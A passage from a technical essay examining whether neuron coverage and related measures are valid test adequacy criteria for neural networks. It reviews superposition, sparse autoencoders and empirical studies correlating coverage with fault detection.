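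Neuron coverage gives every neuron equal weight, although neurons within one network also differ in importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons mattered for recognizing most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Polysemantic neurons are a more direct problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, relay three examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the image classifier ResNet50:

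| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick; wild boars |
| 1506 | clock faces; tall ground-walking birds; combination locks |
| 696 | hedge mazes; toy terriers |

One photograph of a lipstick is enough to cover neuron 1929, even if the test suite contains no boars. The second premise may be true of this neuron, but once it has fired, coverage can't show that half of its behaviour remains untested.

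A typical example in language models is a neuron that fires on the word "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. A test that uses the river sense will cover this neuron whether or not it really represents two features.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) developed the idea with networks small enough to inspect completely.

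They start from the view that a network represents features as directions. One reason for this view is a well-known result about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. Taking the embedding of "king", subtracting that of "man" and adding that of "woman" gives roughly the embedding of "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. On this view, a layer's activations are a sum

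h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the input and wᵢ is its direction.

A layer with 100 neurons has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents 300 features, some directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up part of any overlapping feature that is also present, which researchers call interference. Most features are rare. Few images contain a boar, for example, and fewer contain both a boar and a lipstick. Interference is seldom serious when overlapping features rarely occur together, but it would make the arrangement useless if most features were present most of the time.

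*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only the first is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present, they cancel to give h = 0, and the network detects neither.

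Suppose two features share one number, h, and each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are present in only one input in 10,000, so the network rarely goes wrong. If it reserved the number for the first feature, it would miss the second in one input in 100, so sharing is better. Sharing works only because max(0, h) is nonlinear. The best linear readout recovers just half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

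Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where f is the list of features, the columns of W are the features' directions and b is a bias. When the features were rare enough, the networks learned to represent more features than they had dimensions. In one learned arrangement, three features lie in a plane at 120° to each other. When only one of them is active, it contributes a negative amount to the reconstructed values of the other two, and the ReLU sets those values to zero.

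Toy models make it plausible that superposition occurs in large networks, but they do not prove it. The researchers chose the features in the toy models, while the features of a large trained network are usually unknown.

### Two neurons and three features

A small example, a layer of two neurons that represents three features, shows how superposition would affect neuron coverage. The activations below are for each feature when it is present alone.

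| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and no scaling, coverage has little to do with how many features the tests exercise:

| Test suite | Features exercised | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One input with A | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| One input with A, one with B | 2 of 3 | 100% |
| One input with C | 1 of 3 | 100% |
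| One input each with A, B and C | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The suite with A and B reaches 100% without testing C. The input with C reaches 100% alone, without testing A or B separately, so a developer who stops adding tests at 100% may stop after one input.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer detects C by computing max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the two activations. It outputs 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. If its outgoing weight is wrong, the network may give the wrong output for every input with C, and the suite with A and B cannot reveal the error. Measuring coverage of the next layer would show the gap in the suite, because this neuron stays at 0 on A and B. But this works only if that layer has a separate neuron for C, which superposition makes doubtful.

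Changing the threshold doesn't help. At 0.8, the suite with A and B still has 100% coverage, while the input with C covers neither neuron. The k-multisection measure, which divides each neuron's range into sections, does a little better. With four sections between 0 and 1, A and B together cover 50% of the sections, and adding C raises this to 75%. But adding a faint A, (0.7, 0), and a faint B, (0, 0.7), instead of C also raises it to 75%. As with the red-nosed face in the previous section, it matters that both neurons are active at once.

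### Two other causes of polysemantic neurons

Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can make neurons polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons has only two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron stands for one of them. Rotating the activations by 45° moves the features to about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and the network has lost no information. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether the features can still be read, rather than by what single neurons respond to.

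Rotation also changes coverage. At a threshold of 0.5, an input with the first feature covers one neuron before the rotation and both afterwards. The difference between rotation and superposition matters mainly for repairing the measure. After a rotation, it would be enough to find better axes and count those, but under superposition there are more features than neurons, and nobody knows how many.

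Shared spelling is a further complication in language models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ask whether a neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks has compressed two concepts or is responding to the word. Using 407 words with several meanings and nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they compared activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning, and for pairs that shared a meaning but not the word.

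A shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning in all nine models. In the largest, Llama 2 70B from 2023, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Standard measures of polysemanticity would count much of the overlap from shared words as superposition. Among the neurons those measures flagged, about 57% of the input pairs that activated the same neuron shared a word form. This figure will be lower in ordinary text, because every word in this test had several meanings.

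Ait Hou and Hwa's proposed correction reclassifies only 6.5 to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They regard this as a conservative lower bound. Word form therefore accounts for some apparent superposition, but their results do not explain most of the flagged neurons.

A neuron that detects the word "bank" has a single coherent feature, so in one sense it supports the first premise. But it is not much use for testing, because a test suite that mentions only riverbanks covers the neuron without checking whether the model understands the financial meaning.

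### The case for neurons in language models

There is a good theoretical reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions. A network applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating the values first changes the result, even if the rotation is undone afterward. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get about (1.4, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Because the activation function acts differently along different axes, training may line features up with neurons. Bau and colleagues could rotate AlexNet's activations without harming the network only because they did so after the activation function.

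Nonlinearity favours the neuron axes, but it also makes superposition workable. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that networks use nonlinearity to handle the interference between overlapping features, as in the example above with the shared number h. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer the best recent evidence for neurons. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that are enough to produce a particular behaviour, in the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and fixed the rest at their average activation. The circuit counted as faithful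 if the preference remained. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit's neurons, to see whether the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured a layer's output after the layer had combined its neurons' activations. Measuring each neuron directly after the activation function gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

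This is serious evidence against the claim that single neurons are meaningless in language models, but small circuits alone do not justify neuron coverage. Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons are enough for one behaviour. They do not show whether those neurons also serve other behaviours. In the two-neuron layer above, the circuit for C consists of both neurons, and each also represents another feature. A test suite can activate every neuron in a circuit, on separate inputs, without ever triggering the behaviour the circuit produces.

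### Counting sparse-autoencoder features

If neurons are the wrong unit, one could try to find the features and count those. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a common version, which works in three steps:

1. Multiply the layer's activations h by a matrix and add a bias, which gives a much longer list of numbers. Their list is 32 times as long as h.
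2. Keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the result by a second matrix to produce an approximation of h.

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between h and its approximation. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise. In an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, one of 34 million entries was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

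Feature coverage would then be the share of entries that a test suite activates at least once. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions of A, B and C exactly and keeps only the largest number (k = 1).

| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Entry kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | A |
| B: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | B |
| C: (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | C |

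The suite with A and B now gets 67% instead of 100%, and the single input with C gets 33%. These are the values a coverage measure should give. The measure still fails when A and B occur together, because their sum (1, 1) lies in the same direction as C and the autoencoder keeps C. If the features are rare and independent, this will rarely happen.

Real autoencoders do not learn the directions exactly, and several of their known failures would distort a count:

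- **Unstable features.** Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this among the failure modes, along with duplicate features and dead ones that never activate. Duplicates would count one feature twice, and dead features would keep coverage below 100% whatever the tests.
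- **Split and absorbed features.** An autoencoder may divide one feature into several, for example a "dog" feature into one for each breed. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that the "dog" entry stays silent on poodles. The number of features depends partly on the size of dictionary that the researcher chose.
- **Missing features.** The approximation of h is imperfect, and Arora and colleagues object that the remainder is uninterpretable. A feature that exists only in the remainder will never appear in the count.
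- **Mixed meanings.** In the autoencoders that Ait Hou and Hwa examined, 18 to 36% of the features active on words with several meanings did not distinguish between them. Quadrupling the dictionary for GPT-2 made almost no difference. One feature labelled as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" was active on 47.5% of all inputs.
- **Unused features.** Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, marks plural nouns with more features than affect its choice of verb. Activating such a feature need not exercise any behaviour that matters to the task.

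A good score on the usual evaluations doesn't rule these problems out. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

These failures matter less when a developer compares two test suites on the same model using one fixed autoencoder, because the duplicates, dead features and gaps are the same for both suites. The comparison may still be useful, provided it also holds with autoencoders trained from other random starts. Comparing two models is much harder because each would need its own autoencoder, and a difference in coverage could come from the autoencoders as easily as from the models or the tests.

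## Whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test suite

The third premise of the argument for neuron coverage is that exercising more neurons exposes more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that in ordinary Java programs, the correlation between code coverage and fault detection was weaker among test suites of the same size.

Suppose one suite of 10 tests covers 30% of a program and finds 3 faults, while another suite of 10 covers 40% and finds 2. A suite of 100 tests covers 70% and finds 9 faults, while another suite of 100 covers 80% and finds 8. Across all four suites, the rank correlation between coverage and faults found is 0.6, but at either size, the suite with higher coverage finds fewer faults.

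Test suite size also makes the early evidence for neuron coverage hard to interpret, because Ma and colleagues did not compare the adversarial digits they added with the same number of extra ordinary digits. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison for ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs. It used the k-multisection measure, which divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many the tests reach. It generated the adversarial images with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

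| Test suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary photographs | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial photographs | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary photographs | 64.50% |

The ordinary photographs raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did. This result comes from only one model and one attack, but it shows that when coverage rises after adversarial inputs are added, the increase may come entirely from the larger number of inputs.

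### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues then held suite size fixed. They used nine combinations of model and data, covering digits, photographs, road images and spoken words. For each combination, they made an altered copy of every test input and drew 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of altered inputs. They computed the rank correlation across suites between coverage and the share of altered inputs. They used four attacks on the photograph and digit classifiers, two kinds of alteration for the steering models and one attack on the speech model, which gave 29 coefficients per measure. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs led to the same conclusions.

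| Model and data | Alteration | Neuron coverage | Top-k | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | fast gradient sign | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | fast gradient sign | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | Carlini–Wagner | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet photographs | Carlini–Wagner | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
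| Chauffeur, road images | blocked patches | 0.27 | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | attack on the transcription | −0.79 | −0.96 | −0.51 | −0.04 | 0.19 |

Correlations for plain neuron coverage ranged from −0.86 to 0.34 across the 29 comparisons. The k-multisection measure reached 0.4, the study's threshold for a moderate correlation, in only one comparison and was significantly negative in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with correlations of at least 0.4 in five comparisons and significantly negative ones in three. Chen and colleagues also tried a more elaborate measure, based on whether a sign change in one neuron affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Its correlation was −0.54 on the one model they tested it on.

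Which test suite looks best can depend heavily on the choice of coverage measure. For Chauffeur, a steering model, the suites with the highest k-multisection coverage had the fewest altered images, while those with the highest strong activation coverage had the most. Blocking part of the camera image presumably pushes some neurons beyond their training range. Strong activation coverage counts those neurons, whereas k-multisection coverage counts only activations within the range.

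Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.72 and 0.14 in the two ResNet-20 rows to the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount and so produces images further from ordinary ones. If they are right, strong activation coverage mostly detects distortion. That would also explain why adding Carlini–Wagner images left the coverage unchanged for one of the classifiers that Ma and colleagues tested.

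They had more success with surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019. It scores each input by how unusual its activations are compared with those from the training data, divides the range of scores into 1,000 sections and counts how many the suite reaches. The likelihood-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine combinations, including about 0.91 for the digit classifier. The correlation stayed below 0.2 on ImageNet photographs.

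Surprise coverage also needs an upper limit on the scores to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the top tenth of scores, the coefficient for digits under the fast gradient sign method fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and the one for ResNet-20 fell from 0.71 to −0.86. There is no established way to set the limit, so the 0.91 result is hard to rely on in practice.

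### Raising coverage on purpose

Test generators use coverage as a goal, so it also matters what happens when someone deliberately raises it. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two attacks, a version of Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps towards error. To each they added a term that spreads a layer's activity over more neurons. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the quantity to minimise became

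attack objective + λ · Σ D(activity of layer l, uniform activity)

where the sum runs over the targeted layers l. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when every neuron in the layer is equally active. The weight λ sets how much the attack cares about spreading activity compared with fooling the network. The experiment covered six image classifiers and two steering models and produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each, so size could not affect the comparison.

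With no weight on coverage (λ = 0), the attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average. The rate fell to 53% with λ at 1 and 35% with λ at 100,000. This drop doesn't establish that pursuing coverage in particular does harm, because any second goal would draw the search away from the first. The same problem affects the experiment by Pei and colleagues, whose search found fewer disagreements when the coverage term was switched on. A control that replaced the coverage term with an unrelated term of equal weight would show how much of the effect comes from simply having a second goal.

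The correlations between coverage and attack success are more mixed. There were 64 combinations of model, attack and coverage threshold:

| Correlation between coverage and attack success | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Positive | 23, of which 2 were strong (above 0.7) |
| Negative | 33 |
| None available | 8 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that coverage has no dependable relation to defect detection. Under the same attack and threshold, a digit classifier with 5 layers had a coefficient of −0.23, while one of the same type with 10 layers had a coefficient of 0.76. For ResNet-56, a photograph classifier, five of the eight coefficients were between 0.5 and 0.6, so a developer working only on that model might reasonably have decided that coverage was useful.

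The added term also raised coverage only modestly. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the term raised this by roughly four percentage points, a relative increase of about 17%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about suites with far higher coverage than usual.

Harel-Canada and colleagues used three criteria, including defects and how natural the images looked. They measured naturalness with two scores from research on image generators. One is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The other compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals. Of 64 results, one showed a strong relation between higher coverage and greater naturalness, and 44 showed a negative relation. A test suite full of unnatural images is less useful even if the model fails on them,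 because the failures may never occur in use.

The last criterion was whether the suite drew a balanced range of answers from the model. They used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

where pᵢ is the share of answers in class i and k is the number of classes. With ten classes, equal shares give 1, a single repeated answer gives 0, and an equal split between two classes gives 0.30. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with balance in 3 of 64 results and a negative correlation in 21. Some classes activate more neurons than others to begin with, so a search for coverage tends to push images towards those classes.

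### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Developers can also use failed tests to repair a model by adding them to the training data with the right labels. If high-coverage tests expose more important faults, retraining on them should produce a better model. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that this retraining did not reliably improve the model, and that their measures of model quality did not consistently improve as coverage increased.

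Yang and colleagues replicated the study with a larger model and an additional dataset of satellite images, and got the same result. They also changed the procedure to resemble the way developers repeatedly test and update a model:

1. Take a batch of training images and alter them at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them.
2. Keep the altered images that the current model misreads and that increase its neuron coverage.
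3. Add them to the training data, retrain the model and measure its quality.
4. Repeat with the next batch and the retrained model.

A second run kept only misread images that did not increase coverage. Both runs added misread images to the training data, so that alone can't explain a difference between the resulting models. Yang and colleagues compared the models on 11 measures, such as the share of adversarial examples they misread and their confidence in wrong answers, and found no significant differences. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if coverage had no effect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487.

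Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none, and two of the measures had p-values fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Still, a large benefit from coverage would probably have appeared in at least some of the 11 measures.

Yang and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, a program that alters images at random and uses coverage to guide its search, with two gradient-based attacks. The gradient-based attacks caused significantly more misclassifications. Yan and colleagues had found that retraining a model on images from a gradient-based attack made it more resistant to that attack, but in the replication this retraining significantly lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures caused by the gradient-based attacks. Retrained models were also less accurate on ordinary images than the originals.

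This may be the best argument for keeping coverage-guided tools, because a tool that finds fewer failures is still worth running if it finds different ones. Yan and colleagues suggested that the difference came from rotation and blurring, which the gradient-based attacks cannot perform. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in contrast, brightness, individual pixels and noise, gradient-based retraining still did not protect the model.

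DeepHunter has yet to be compared with a version of itself that has coverage guidance switched off. Changing the brightness of an image at random might reveal a weakness that a gradient-based attack misses, even if neuron coverage is never measured. Until someone runs that comparison on the same images, the different failures support using varied alterations but are only weak evidence for using coverage.

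### The search for adversarial inputs as the explanation

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation before most of these results appeared. Coverage measures divide a network's possible activity into many small regions. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist throughout those regions, while the available natural inputs are sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find them wherever it looks. The search may also raise coverage by visiting many regions, so people can mistake higher coverage for the reason it found errors.

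If so, removing coverage from the search should not reduce the number of failures found. The results fit this well. The attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues used were most successful without the coverage term, and the gradient-based attacks in the replication by Yang and colleagues found more failures than the coverage-guided program.

The explanation also implies that suites of the same size should have similar coverage whether their inputs are adversarial or ordinary. This holds in many of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, who similarly attribute their weak correlations to adversarial inputs lying in the same regions as natural ones. It does not hold for strongly distorted images, which push neuron activations beyond their training range and so raise boundary and strong activation coverage.

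For the speech model, top-k coverage fell almost steadily as the share of adversarial recordings rose, with a coefficient of −0.96. The coefficient would be close to zero if those recordings activated neurons in the same way as ordinary ones. Adversarial inputs can evidently change coverage a great deal, but whether they raise or lower it depends on the model, the measure and the attack.

Li and colleagues' explanation of why coverage-guided searches find failures is therefore probably right, but it doesn't account for every correlation. The early positive results came mostly from adding adversarial examples to a suite and making it larger. When suite size is held fixed, positive correlations remain in some suites that contain adversarial examples, especially when those examples are crude.

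### Ordinary inputs

A model in use mostly receives ordinary inputs, and it still gets some of them wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with suites of unaltered inputs, correlating coverage with the share of inputs the model got wrong. None of the 61 correlation coefficients, which included those for surprise coverage, reached 0.4. About 74% were not statistically significant, 21% were weakly positive and 5% were negative.

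Part of the reason is that the error rate varies little between random suites. ResNet-20 is 91.45% accurate, so it misclassifies about 86 photographs in a random suite of 1,000, and between 77 and 94 in roughly two-thirds of such suites. Other differences between the suites can easily obscure the effect of such a small variation on coverage. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the share of altered inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

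Chen and colleagues attribute the results on natural inputs to the small number of natural errors, but even with a less accurate model, error rates would vary little between random suites. VGG-19 misclassifies about 35% of ImageNet photographs, yet two-thirds of random 1,000-image suites would have an error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of that. A fairer test would mix misclassified and correctly classified natural images in random proportions, as the original experiment did with adversarial and ordinary images. The results on natural inputs are therefore weaker evidence against coverage than they first appear, though they do not support it either.

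### Counting causes instead of errors

Another possible objection to all these results is that the studies count every wrong answer as a separate fault. Harel-Canada and colleagues count successful attacks, and Yang and colleagues count misread images when they compare search methods. For the steering models, Harel-Canada and colleagues divide the steering angle into 2° intervals and count a move to another interval as an error, so even a tiny change counts if it crosses a boundary.

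In the two-pixel network from the first section, neuron C causes the network to misread 13 daylight images. A test suite with all 13 images is 13 times as good as a suite with one of them if we count errors, but the two are equally good if we count causes, because deleting neuron C fixes all 13 errors. Pei and colleagues used a version of this argument to defend their coverage term after it reduced the number of failures found, but they did not count causes.

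Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, developed a way to estimate that count. They collected the training and test images that a model misread and used another network, VGG-16, to describe each image by 512 features. They added the correct class and the model's wrong answer to each description, compressed the descriptions to fewer dimensions, and clustered images that lay close together. They counted each cluster as one fault. All but a small number of the 9,270 images that a LeNet-5 digit classifier misread fell into 85 clusters.

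To check whether each cluster has a common cause, they took the ten largest clusters from each of two photograph classifiers. For each cluster, they retrained the classifier on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%.

| Model | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
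| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The original models scored zero on all these images by definition. The large gap between the columns is good evidence that the clusters partly reflect the causes of the errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues attribute the improvement on other clusters to related faults, but some of it may come from retraining itself, since a retrained network rarely makes exactly the same mistakes as before. Retraining without any of the misread images would show how large this effect is.

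They then drew 60 random suites of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and compared coverage with the number of clusters that each suite reached. They also tested geometric diversity, which depends only on the images and needs no access to the model under test:

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

V is a matrix with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in suite S, and det is the determinant. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, so it is larger when the images' features differ more. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. It falls to 0.36 if the second image's features are (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first's, and to 0 if the two images are identical.

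The table summarises the rank correlations with the number of faults for four pairs of model and dataset. Three pairs use digit or clothing classifiers, and the fourth uses the 12-layer photograph classifier. Each row combines 20 coefficients, one for each pair at each suite size.

| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
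| k-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Each coefficient is based on only 60 test suites, so values between about −0.25 and 0.25 are compatible with no relation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage does not correlate with faults. That conclusion is slightly too strong for top-k coverage, because all 20 coefficients were positive, though most were small. Only two of the coefficients for neuron coverage were statistically significant, both for the same digit classifier.

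Diversity was more consistent, but a correlation of 0.31 is still weak. Under the assumptions of the table in the first section, the more diverse of two suites would reveal more faults about 60% of the time. Diversity may also have an unfair advantage, because VGG-16 supplies the features both for measuring diversity and for defining the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked one version of this problem by clustering the whole test set, including images that the model classified correctly. Suites that reached more of these clusters did not reach significantly more faults. This makes it less likely that diversity simply predicts how many clusters of any kind a suite reaches, but repeating the analysis with features from a different network would be more convincing.

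The definition of a fault affected the results. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the share of misread images instead of clusters and found no significant correlation with either diversity or coverage. This is somewhat surprising for small suites. LeNet-5 misreads about 12 images in a suite of 100, and if its 85 clusters were equally large, those errors would fall into about 11 of them, so the two counts would be almost the same. In a suite of 1,000, about 122 errors would fall into roughly 65 clusters, so counting clusters instead of errors makes a much bigger difference.

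Neuron coverage's correlation with the number of distinct causes of failure averaged only 0.09 here, although counting causes should favour it if, as Pei and colleagues argued, its advantage is the variety of faults it finds. A measure that does not use the network under test did better.

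## Coverage of whole layers, and coverage in language models

Neuron coverage checks each neuron separately, so it cannot detect a combination such as a nose and the colour red in the same image. Later measures use many neurons at once. Some compare an input's activations with those of the training data, others trace the input's path through the network, and Neural Coverage measures how the neurons in a layer vary together.

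### Distance from the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that a good test input differs from the training data, but not so much that it becomes irrelevant. They record the input's activation trace, which is the list of activations of a chosen set of neurons, and compare it with the traces of the training inputs. They call the result surprise adequacy. The distance-based version works in three steps:

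1. Among the training inputs that the model puts in the same class as the new input, find the one with the nearest trace. Call the distance between the two traces a.
2. Starting from that training input, find the nearest trace of a training input in any other class. Call this distance b.
3. Divide a by b.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model classifies a new image, with trace (1, 3), as a 4. The nearest training image that it also classifies as a 4 has trace (1, 1), so a is 2. From that image, the nearest training image in another class has trace (5, 1), so b is 4 and the surprise is 0.5. The calculation uses the model's answer, so the new image needs no label. If the image is really a 9, its trace will probably be further from those of the training 4s than a real 4's would, so surprise is likely to be high when the model is wrong.

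The likelihood-based version also works for models without classes, such as those that predict a steering angle. It estimates how densely the training traces fill the region around the new trace:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(trace of x − trace of training input i)

surprise = −log f(x)

Here n is the number of training inputs, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two traces are the same. An input whose trace lies in a sparse region has a low f(x) and therefore a high surprise.

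Unlike neuron coverage, surprise gives a meaningful score to a single input. Kim, Feldt and Yoo trained simple classifiers to recognise adversarial examples from their surprise scores, using 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, and tested them on 9,000 of each. The best classifier for digits separated the two groups perfectly, and the best for small photographs ranked a random adversarial image above a random ordinary one about 95% of the time.

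Surprise coverage loses much of this detail because it counts how many sections of the score range a suite reaches. Each input has one score, so it reaches at most one section. With 1,000 sections, a suite of 100 inputs cannot reach more than 10% of them, and 100 inputs that expose different faults but have similar scores may all fall into one section.

Surprise coverage also rises for reasons unrelated to variety. Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs from a test set of 10,000. On the classifier ResNet50, the copies reached 423 sections that the training data had not, compared with 196 for the original test set. The noise made the copies less familiar to the network but added no new scenes.

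### Paths through the network

A path is a chain of neurons, one from each of several successive layers. A network has far too many paths to count them all. Three layers of 100 neurons each contain a million paths, and each path has eight possible states if its neurons can be on or off.

Neuron path coverage, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, considers only the neurons that matter most to the answer. It finds them with relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions. The neurons with the highest relevance scores form the input's path. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the measure then divides the distances between paths into sections and counts the sections the tests reach.

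The two-pixel network shows why relevance could help. Its output is 2A − 2B + C, so on the misread image (9, 10) neuron B contributes −2 and neuron C contributes 8.5. Neuron C never makes the largest contribution on the dusk images used for training. In daylight it does so on 26 images, and the network misreads 13 of them. Strong activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed their training maximum, flags 96 images to catch the same 13 errors. Another advantage of contributions is that rescaling a neuron does not change them.

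A real network is much harder to divide into contributions than this one, and the method needs the network's weights as well as its activations. Yuan et al. and Ren et al. both left neuron path coverage out of their experiments, partly because relevance propagation does not suit models that generate text or images. Their results therefore do not show whether neuron path coverage works better than the measures they tested.

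### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) to avoid thresholds and sections. It uses the variance of each neuron, which is the average squared difference between its activations and their mean, and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is the average product of the two neurons' differences from their means. A neuron's covariance with itself is therefore its variance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

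NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The outer sum runs over the layers l, mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and the inner sums run over all pairs of neurons in that layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs give activations of 1 and 3 on the first neuron and 2 and 6 on the second. The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 2. The covariance appears twice in the sum, once for each order of the two neurons, so the layer's NLC is (1 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

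The design follows eight requirements that Yuan and colleagues set for a coverage measure. It should describe neurons' continuous outputs, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs and how densely those outputs cluster. It should also be able to use training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation when new inputs arrive and need no settings from the user. They judged that none of 12 earlier measures meets all eight. None of the requirements concerns faults, and a measure can meet them all even if coverage falls when a test suite grows.

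NLC can fall even when a new test exercises a feature that earlier tests did not. In the two-neuron layer that represents three features, an input with feature A, (1, 0), and an input with feature B, (0, 1), together have an NLC of 0.25. Adding an input with feature C, (0.7, 0.7), lowers NLC to 0.17 because the new input lies closer to the average than the other two do.

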